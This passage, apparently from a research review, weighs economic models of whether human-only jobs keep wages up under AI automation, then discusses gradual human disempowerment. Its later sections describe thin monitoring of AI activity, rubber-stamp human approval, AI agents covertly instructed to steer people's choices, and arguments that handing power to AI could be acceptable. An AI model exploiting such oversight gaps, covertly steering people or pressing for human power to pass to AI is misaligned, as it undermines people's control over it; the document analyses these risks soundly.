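The formal research doesn't resolve the question. In some of Susskind's models, wages go to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a more optimistic model, but it depends heavily on the economy continuing to create new tasks that suit people.

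### Nostalgic jobs

If buyers want a worker because she is human, she is in a stronger position than Lucia, since a cheaper machine isn't the same product. Korinek and Juelfs call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They argue that these jobs can survive only under three conditions.

How much paid work human identity could preserve depends partly on whether people can tell humans from machines. A robot priest that understood the human psyche better than any real priest might pass for human, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes. It also depends on whether people still prefer humans when the machine has an equal or better record. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that they always will, and say it may come to seem "brutish" to insist on human drivers if automated cars kill far fewer people. The preference may last longer for priests, since Americans objected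 to AI clergy even when they imagined an AI that did the job better. Imas suggests that evolution could also sustain the preference, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children.

The remaining condition is that people have enough money to hire one another. Wages alone can't provide it, because some of what workers earn goes to the owners of machines. A town's residents might own no machines, and spend 60% of their income on each other's services and 40% on machine-made goods. If outsiders pay the residents $100 for their work, the residents pay each other another $60, then $36, and so on. Wages total $250 by the time the original $100 has all gone to the machine owners. The town needs a constant supply of new money from capital owners, or from a government that taxes them.

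Korinek and Juelfs think nostalgic jobs could keep wages above subsistence if enough of them meet these conditions. If too few do, people will compete for them and drive the pay down.

A government could add to these jobs by restricting automation, but the lost output would grow over time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models a planner who slows automation when the labor share would otherwise fall rapidly. The loss is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced, so the temptation to lift the restriction would keep increasing.

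### Imas's case for the relational sector

Imas is more hopeful about demand. His first example is Starbucks, which sells a standardized product that machines can easily make. The company tried to run its stores with more automation and fewer workers, then decided this had been a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas per store and undoing some of the automation. According to its chief executive, Brian Niccol, more customers stayed once they had comfortable seats, ceramic cups and handwritten notes. This is only weak evidence of demand for human workers, because a café can provide ceramic cups and comfortable seats without baristas.

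Imas's general argument starts from the history of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Machines made farms far more productive and food cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries. Imas expects AI to lower the prices of all standardized goods in the same way. This would make people richer in real terms, and they would spend more of their income in the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what they pay for.

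The middle of his argument relies on a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri. They estimated that income effects, meaning changes in what people buy as they get richer, explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors, and that changes in relative prices explain about a quarter. So even if AI made every product cheaper at the same rate, we would expect spending to shift.

Imas uses the current spending of the rich as evidence that spending would shift toward work done by people. In a 2022 US survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He thinks such spending can keep growing because much of it satisfies a desire for things other people want and can't have, which is hard to exhaust. His auction of art prints suggested that AI-made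 goods satisfy this desire less well.

A family paying for a tutor may want the teaching and not care whether a human does it. Until recently machines couldn't do most of this work, so past spending on services doesn't show how much of it was for having a human provide them. Comin and his colleagues show that people buy different things as they get richer, but not that they will keep buying human work when a machine offers the same service.

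Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall, and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is less confident about poorer countries, many of which make standardized goods for richer ones. By his count, relational sectors such as education, care and hospitality already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, or about three in ten workers.

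But much of what those people do isn't relational. Imas's example is a doctor who fills in insurance forms and calls drug companies as well as talking to patients. Suppose she spends two hours of an eight-hour day on the conversations, and machines take over the other six. The clinic could then see the same patients with a quarter of the doctors. To keep every doctor in work, patients would have to want four times as much conversation. Imas thinks demand could grow considerably, because the visit would be cheaper and the doctor could give patients her full attention, but he says nobody has the data to know by how much.

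Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Imas also takes seriously a pessimistic scenario in which wages collapse while the owners of capital still have money but already have all they want. The economy could then shrink for lack of buyers. Imas now thinks this is very unlikely, because the owners would have to stop investing as well as stop shopping. He calls relational goods a "release valve" because rich people can keep wanting them after they have enough of everything else. But if only a few people were rich, they would need to buy an enormous number of personal services to employ everyone else.

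### How a mild preference could take over the economy

Trammell doubts that human work will keep a large share of income, yet he has produced the simplest argument that it could. In his essay for Forethought, people get satisfaction *u* from machine output *K* and human work *L*:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine output can give people at most 10 units of satisfaction, however much of it they have, and human work can give them at most 1. People can live well without human work, and they never want it very badly.

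What matters for prices is how much satisfaction one more unit adds, which economists call marginal utility. Here it is 10e^−K for machine output and e^−L for human work. Prices have to be proportional to these amounts, because otherwise buyers could do better by switching from one to the other. If people earn everything spent on human work and capital owners earn the rest, then

labor share = Le^−L / (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

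The quantity of human work, *L*, can't grow much because there is at most one worker per person, so we can hold it at 1 while machine output increases.

| Machine output *K* | Price of a unit of machine output, in units of human work | Total spending on machine output, in units of human work | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 4.06 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 52% |
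| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 99% |

The labor share rises because the price of machine goods falls faster than their quantity grows. When *K* doubles from 5 to 10, the price of each unit falls by a factor of almost 150, so twice as many goods cost about one seventy-fourth as much in total. People who already have plenty of machine goods would rather have a concert ticket than more of them. At *K* = 10, human work provides only about 6% of people's satisfaction but takes 99% of their spending. Machine goods are then like tap water, which people need to survive but spend little on.

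Human work is also a luxury in this model. With five units of machine output and one unit of human work per person, someone with less than 38% of the average income buys no human work. As a person's budget grows without limit, the share spent on human work approaches about five-sixths.

Trammell thinks economists have overlooked this possibility because their usual models combine everything into a single "output", which people can either consume or turn into machines. In such a model, labor keeps a high share only if people remain necessary for making machines as well as for giving concerts. He finds it more natural to separate the two, so that robots could build more robots without human help and human performers could still be scarce.

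A similar calculation appears in a debate about growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked whether a preference for human-made goods would stop AI from raising growth above 30% a year. They considered an economy where people insist on humans for a fraction *f* of tasks, machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else, and workers move to the human-only tasks. Output would then grow by a factor of

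f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that is further from zero when one good is a worse substitute for another. If *f* is 25% and ρ is −2, output grows only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider both values too pessimistic. They put *f* at 5–10% and think goods substitute for each other better than that, which makes the economy roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. They conclude that the preference is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

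This is a reason to doubt that human-only tasks would hold the economy back, but not to doubt that people would be paid for them. The same formula implies that spending on machine goods shrinks to almost nothing as those goods become unlimited, so nearly all income would go to the people doing the other 5–10% of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that AI systems might come to own property and spend money themselves. This could threaten wages, because those systems would have no obvious reason to prefer human baristas.

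### Other things that stay scarce

Trammell doesn't expect his model's outcome to happen. The model assumes that human work is the only scarce thing and that machine output is a single good that people soon tire of. He thinks both assumptions will probably turn out to be wrong.

The money that people no longer spend on ordinary goods could go to human performance, but it could also go to other scarce things, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts, raw materials, cleared flight paths and patented products. Human performance starts with no advantage over these, since arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of the US economy, while mining alone makes up 1.2%. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of the economy.

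Some machine-made goods could also keep their value when they become plentiful, because buyers want more than their rivals have. If one company doubles its marketing, its competitors may have to do the same, and nobody ends up better off. Legal services, cybersecurity and weapons can work this way. Spending could level off in some of these contests, since past some point another lawyer may not change the verdict. But a country that expects the larger army to win every time would always want more weapons.

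Some people may always want more, however much they have. Someone who wants to live for thousands of years could spend almost any sum on medicine. A utilitarian who believes that more happy lives make the world better might pay for machines to run happy artificial minds, and would value the billionth mind as much as the first. In Trammell's model, one rich enough person with such tastes could push labor's share of income toward zero.

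### Goods that take time

Seeing a mediocre play takes an evening as well as money, and Trammell expects the time to become the deciding factor. If machine-made entertainment gets good enough, he thinks people will turn down human performances even when they are free, just as many would pay to avoid sitting through most films. He expects the same to happen with taxis. Once people prefer driverless cars, they won't accept a ride from a human driver, however low the fare.

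To show this formally he changes the model to

u = (1 − L) · N(1 − e^−K) + L

where *L* is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-intrinsic goods and *N* is the quality of what machines provide. An hour spent with a human is an hour without the machine. Whenever N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1, the best choice is to spend no time on human goods at all. If *N* is 1.5, for example, someone with one unit of machine output would spend all her time with human performers, and someone with two units would spend none.

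Because real people like variety, they wouldn't switch so completely. But the argument also applies to goods that compete for things other than time. A meal by a human cook uses up appetite that a better meal could have satisfied, and a handmade chair takes up room in the house.

This argument is less convincing for much of the work Imas has in mind. A patient on a hospital ward and a child in day care will spend the day there whoever looks after them, so choosing a human carer doesn't use up extra time. Patients and parents would have to prefer the machine's care itself.

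### Goods that nobody has invented yet

Trammell relies most on the likelihood that machines will keep giving people new things to buy. Suppose Coke and 7Up were the only sodas, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit while the supply of Coke stayed fixed. People would get tired of 7Up, and Coke's share of soda spending would eventually rise. In reality, Americans drink many times more soda per person than they did a century ago, but Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, because competitors invented new drinks that some customers liked better instead of just making more of one drink.

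He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 making the same mistake about singers. They might have reasoned that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, but that songs would always need singers, so everyone would eventually spend all their money on songs. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on songs. They buy new things such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

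New goods raise the limit on how much satisfaction machine output can give. If *N* now stands for that limit, the model becomes

u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

With *K* and *N* both at 10 and *L* at 1, the labor share is 9%. If *K* rises to 100 with no new inventions, the share rises to 99%. If inventions also raise *N* to 100, it falls to 1%. The labor share therefore depends on whether inventors can keep up with production, and in future the inventors may be machines too.

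Using recent US data, the economist Joachim Hubmer reported in 2023 that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to produce across the whole supply chain. Rising incomes should therefore have increased labor's share of income, but it fell because technology was making production more dependent on capital at the same time. Hubmer calls this a race between preferences and technology. His figures cover all labor, most of which people hired because no machine could do the job, so we can't tell from them whether demand for human identity alone would offset the effect of technology. It would presumably offset less than demand for skill and identity together.

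### Rich people who would rather invest

Some people expect the rich to compete for status by hiring large human staffs. Trammell replies that they can also compete by owning things that make money, such as sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies. Some billionaires may just want to top the list of the richest people. Those who invest get richer faster than those who spend. If two people start out equally rich, but the investor's fortune grows by 10% a year and the spender's by 5%, the investor will have over 100 times as much after a century. The economy will then mostly produce what the investor wants.

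Today even an investor like this creates jobs, because people have to build the data centers. Once robots can build more robots, only spending on human-intrinsic goods would create jobs.

On Patel's podcast, Imas answered that rich people usually accumulate money to win admiration, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Patel and Trammell thought those fortunes were spent largely because their owners died, and then heirs wasted the money or foundations gave it away. Either could stop happening if people live much longer or set up trusts that never spend. Imas also argued that returns on investment will fall if people already have all the machine-made goods they want, which would encourage the rich to spend more. He conceded that someone who wanted wealth for its own sake would behave as Patel described, but he thinks such people are rare. He had no answer to the suggestion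 that a couple of them would be enough if wealth is very concentrated.

### The published exchange

Imas suggested in his essay that Trammell was asking what happens to the labor share in the very long run, while he himself was asking where spending and jobs go as AI makes standardized goods cheap. Trammell replied in the comments that, if so, his own question was the one that mattered for the future of the labor share. He objected in particular to Imas's advice to look at what billionaires buy. Rich people have spent more than others on artisans and performers since the Dark Ages. Ordinary people have since become hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors gave them other things to want. The middle class of the future may not spend like today's billionaires, just as Americans with ordinary incomes today don't live like medieval lords with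 many servants.

Imas replied that medieval lords couldn't choose between a handmade shirt and an excellent machine-made one, whereas today's billionaires can, and many still buy the handmade one. He also argued that performers are the wrong example, because the human element is already part of a large section of the economy if one counts teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He expects it to become more prominent as machines take over the rest of each job.

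Trammell accepted part of this. If medicine and coffee are partly relational, he wrote, then spending on relational goods may have risen a lot over time, and could rise further. But he didn't think the spending of today's billionaires was any guide, because they may be buying handmade things only until somebody invents something they like better. Imas admitted he had overstated the difference between their questions.

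Imas is right that singers are a poor test, since recordings let a few of them serve everyone, while a recording can't replace a nurse at a patient's bedside. But he gets his large number by counting whole occupations, and the number of hospital workers doesn't show how many patients would pay extra for a human if a machine could nurse them equally well. Evidence from the first few years of widespread AI use hasn't settled the question either.

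### Jobs and pay so far

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) compared US occupations between early 2023 and mid-2026. In occupations where AI had become able to do more of the work, total employment didn't fall relative to other occupations, but the number of workers under 30 did. It fell by about 8% for a difference in AI exposure roughly equal to that between the average office job and the average computer job. Most of the decline was in office work, particularly customer service. Healthcare and service occupations kept their young workers.

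The customer service figures fit Imas's argument poorly, since the job consists largely of talking to people. Evidently, contact with a human isn't enough to protect a job if customers mainly want their problem solved. The healthcare figures fit better, but AI also can't yet lift a patient or take blood, so they don't show that patients care whether a human does these tasks. Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of these changes.

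AI hasn't had a clear effect on the labor share. According to Haver Analytics, the share fell from 69% to 61% in US private business outside farming between 2000 and 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and the expected further drop hadn't appeared by early 2026. Imas points to research suggesting that even the earlier fall may come from changes in how statisticians count income.

Pay can fall without mass unemployment. Imas said on Patel's podcast that when telephone companies replaced operators with automatic switching between 1920 and 1940, most of the operators found other work, but at lower wages. People who lose jobs to AI could likewise move into care and hospitality and earn less there, especially if millions of others move at the same time.

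### What would settle it

Imas and Trammell both think that some buyers will pay more for a human to do the work, that the labor share may fall, and that machines will keep providing new kinds of goods. They also agree that past automation is an imperfect guide, because it was never complete. Even in US computer and electronics manufacturing, capital receives only about half of the income, counting the work that went into the machines and parts. Both expect AI to produce some goods with no human labor anywhere in the supply chain, which would be new.

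They disagree about how many goods people will want a human to provide, and whether that demand can keep up with new inventions. Imas says economists lack the data to tell. The main US database of job tasks is out of date, and nobody has recorded which tasks customers want a human to do. Dominski and colleagues have scored tasks by whether people keep an advantage through physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment. But their score combines advantages that a better robot could take away with others that it couldn't.

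Imas proposes asking buyers to choose between versions of the same service, one fully automated and another with a human doing a single task. Suppose patients would pay $100 for an automated diagnosis and $130 for the same diagnosis from a doctor who spends half an hour explaining it. The doctor's presence is worth $30, so she can earn at most $60 an hour for it. If patients would pay only $3 extra, she could earn at most $6 an hour, and the clinic would probably let her go. Measuring this extra payment for nursing, teaching and other large occupations would show how many jobs human identity could support at a decent wage. The buyers would have to pay real money, since people often claim preferences they don't act on.

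Researchers would also need to repeat the measurements among richer and poorer buyers. If the extra amount rises faster than income, Imas's mechanism is working. Trammell's argument about investors depends on how much of each additional dollar the very rich spend and how much they reinvest, so measuring that would also be useful.

The effect of future inventions is much harder to measure because, as Patel points out, nobody can ask people how much they would pay for products that don't exist yet. Economists could instead check whether households that bought good new machine-made substitutes in the past spent less on human services afterward. If they did, and didn't return to human services as they got richer, that would support Trammell. If they spent the savings on more time with human teachers, carers and cooks, that would support Imas.

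## Whether human-only roles would keep people in control

People could keep well-paid work that only humans can do and still lose control over how their societies develop. Several arguments about catastrophic risk concern what would happen to human influence if AI could outperform people at nearly everything. In the fullest of these, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence as AI replaces them step by step in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, if companies, governments and consumers each simply choose the more capable performer.

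### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. These systems also need human work to function, which gives the people who run them a reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

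The economic argument starts with consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US output. Most consumers earn their money by working, so companies make what workers want to buy. If AI takes over the work, people lose the wages they would have spent. Companies would also let AI choose suppliers and investments, because a firm that waited for human approval would fall behind its competitors. Production would then follow human wants less closely. Expectations can speed this up, since a student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has little reason to study it.

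Ideas and beliefs have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can write, recommend and absorb ideas themselves, so an ideology could spread without keeping any human followers alive. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat developed in 2023. Users wrote about Sydney online, those posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies will now play the same character after a few lines of prompting.

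Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that relied on taxes from AI companies could become less responsive too. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which a government with obedient machines wouldn't have to worry about.

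Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer rely on their taxes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence, and nearly everything the economy produces may end up serving other purposes. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence in the states around them.

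In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or a state might come to treat them as a nuisance. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that a long, comfortable period could come first. The danger would come when growth made some basic resource scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of artificial minds. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be gone by 2100.

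### Roles with power and roles with income

Some human-only roles carry more power than others. Voters, legislators, judges, company directors and owners can require other people to act or stop them from acting. Performers, baristas and companions earn money and often esteem, but their jobs don't let them change a law or a budget.

Income brings some influence, since people who earn it can buy things, pay taxes and donate to campaigns. If Imas is right that human work will keep a substantial share of income, people will keep more of this influence. But a share of income is a poor measure of bargaining power. In Trammell's model, human work can account for 99% of spending because machine-made goods have become almost free, but nobody could live without those goods. If every musician went on strike, audiences would only miss out on music, while the people or systems controlling the machines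 could force the musicians to give in by cutting off food and electricity.

Ordinary workers have gotten much of their power from jobs in which nobody cares who does the work, such as unloading ships, guarding borders and processing taxes. Machines could take all of these. A government could do without most of the jobs that would stay human because buyers prefer a person. Human-only jobs therefore can't replace the government dependence on workers that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and people would have to rely on roles with formal power to stay in control.

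### Whether an official who follows AI advice still decides

A person with formal power may have little control if they only approve what a machine proposes. Suppose Helen is a member of a parliament that admits only humans. She asks an AI to summarize each bill, draft her amendments and recommend how to vote, and she always takes its advice. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI in this way. Helen would be in a similar position to the British monarch, who still has to approve every act of Parliament, although no monarch has refused since 1708.

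Politicians can take advice and still make their own decisions, however. They already depend on human advisers, and Duvenaud thinks AI advice will make them represent voters better at first. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a more useful test. Human approval is substantive only if the person can examine the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Helen fails this test if her only source of objections is the AI that made the recommendation. She could follow the AI in nine votes out of ten and still pass, if she had independent advisers and could vote the other way when they convinced her.

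Experiments have produced conflicting results on how easily AI advice changes people's decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Anthropic researchers in which AI agents were covertly instructed to favor a particular option. People chose that option 86% of the time. The paper doesn't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents influenced them.

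*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no such effect on a decision about real money. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they gave. This may not hold for legislators, since people may have firmer views about charity than a legislator has about a 400-page banking bill.

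AI advice can also make people's decisions more alike. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who chatted with an AI made more similar choices because they moved toward the considerations it raised, and they became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A parliament whose members all consulted one model might therefore make fewer mistakes, but it would be worse at catching the model's mistakes because the members would tend to share them.

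Lack of time may weaken human authority as much as persuasion does. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. They suggest testing the employees who approve an AI company's most important decisions by slipping in deliberately flawed AI proposals and counting how many the employees reject. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. A government could test its officials the same way. An official who approved nearly all the flawed proposals would not be deciding much, despite holding the position.

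### What rules could protect

The best argument that human-only roles would protect people is that a rule can reserve those roles for humans no matter what machines can do. People don't have to be wiser than an AI to vote, or better at weighing evidence to serve on a jury. A country that votes every four years also loses almost no output by keeping its elections human. Competition therefore puts much less pressure on it to change than on a factory that loses a lot of output by waiting for a person to approve every order.

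Ownership could protect people even if they did no work. As *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical essay on the Alignment Forum, points out, people own the capital now, and if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to human owners. Owners could keep their property without falling behind by letting AI invest it without checking every decision. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. If AI earned half of all income and paid 60% of that in tax, people would still receive 80% of the total, and as the main buyers they could refuse to pay for products and ideas that harmed them.

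Kulveit and colleagues also recommend requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems can own. But they expect such rules to be mostly "stopgaps". The more a rule reduces output, the more a company gains by evading it, and countries that keep strict rules may fall behind countries that don't.

AI companies already feel some of this pressure. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that sessions of its Claude model spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, so removing all the waiting would make a session up to five times as fast. A company that had to keep a human in charge could get much of this speedup by having that person approve requests in seconds, which would obey the rule but leave almost no time to think. Duvenaud expects governments to face similar pressure. He thinks politicians will promise human oversight and voters will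 support it, but competition will make the promises too hard to keep.

Property rights protect owners only as far as others are willing to respect them. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Owners who neither ran the machine economy nor understood it would be in an even weaker position. Votes also depend on others respecting them, since a government whose police and soldiers were machines could ignore an election without human help.

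People might also give up the reserved roles willingly. The essay on the Alignment Forum is skeptical of the scenario overall, but it describes how people could come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own and choose AI advisers that play down the risks. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research which found that AI suggestions can influence the opinions people express even when they keep the final say. A majority could then legally vote to let machines hold office. It would be hard to tell whether the voters had changed their minds for good reasons or because the machines had talked them into it.

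### Who would lose power

The same essay finds it implausible that everyone would lose power, because it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies could end up powerless if AI did what they wanted. These few dozen people could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and they would have every reason to cooperate to avoid losing power. The essay therefore treats this outcome as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

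If human-only roles would keep people in control, the number of people who hold them matters a great deal. A law that allowed only humans to be ministers, generals and company directors would keep humans in control, but those humans might be a few hundred officials and owners whom nobody else could remove. Votes protect more people because every adult can have one. Ownership would protect most people only if it were much more equal than it is today.

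### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenario treats people as onlookers, because all its feedback loops make matters worse and none leads people to notice and push back. Yet new machines have often provoked resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals whom AI displaces may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

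He calls one possible result a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect or even prevent the technology. Forecasting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

This is a good objection to the idea that people would drift passively into irrelevance, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived, and a strike works only when employers need the strikers. People therefore have the most bargaining power before AI replaces them, when many may not yet see a reason to use it. Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protest once millions of unemployed people have time for it. Jedlička acknowledges that a government might suppress an uprising and end up stronger, and that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before any revolt.

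### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be a catastrophe

Matthew Barnett disputes that losing relative power has to be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, he too uses the English aristocracy as an example. Aristocrats lost influence as industry grew, but they didn't necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. He expects people could live off their property, much as retirees do now, and trade peacefully with AI systems that had different goals. The AI systems might also have interests that deserve moral weight. In a 2024 comment on an earlier paper, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that "disempowerment" can describe a world in which people receive less than 1% of income but live very well.

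Philosophers distinguish power over others from power to do things, and Bales uses both ideas in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* to ask what disempowerment means. Losing one kind of power needs a different name from losing the other, because someone with a tiny share of an enormous economy might have almost no power over it and still have more power to travel, study and stay healthy than anyone alive today.

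The comparison with retirees is only partly reassuring, because workers have a selfish reason to protect pensions that AI systems would lack. Workers expect to grow old themselves, but no AI system expects to become human. Aristocrats also needed the same food and air as everyone else, so a country fit for factory workers was fit for them too, whereas machines could do well in conditions that people couldn't survive. Barnett's outcome therefore requires that the laws protecting people still hold after people have lost the power to enforce them.

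Some people would go further than Barnett and deliberately hand power to AI. The Alignment Forum essay argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to give control to AI that reliably served human interests could be a grave mistake. Duvenaud doesn't rule out that people might choose a future run by other beings, but he wants them to make that choice themselves rather than be forced into it by competition.
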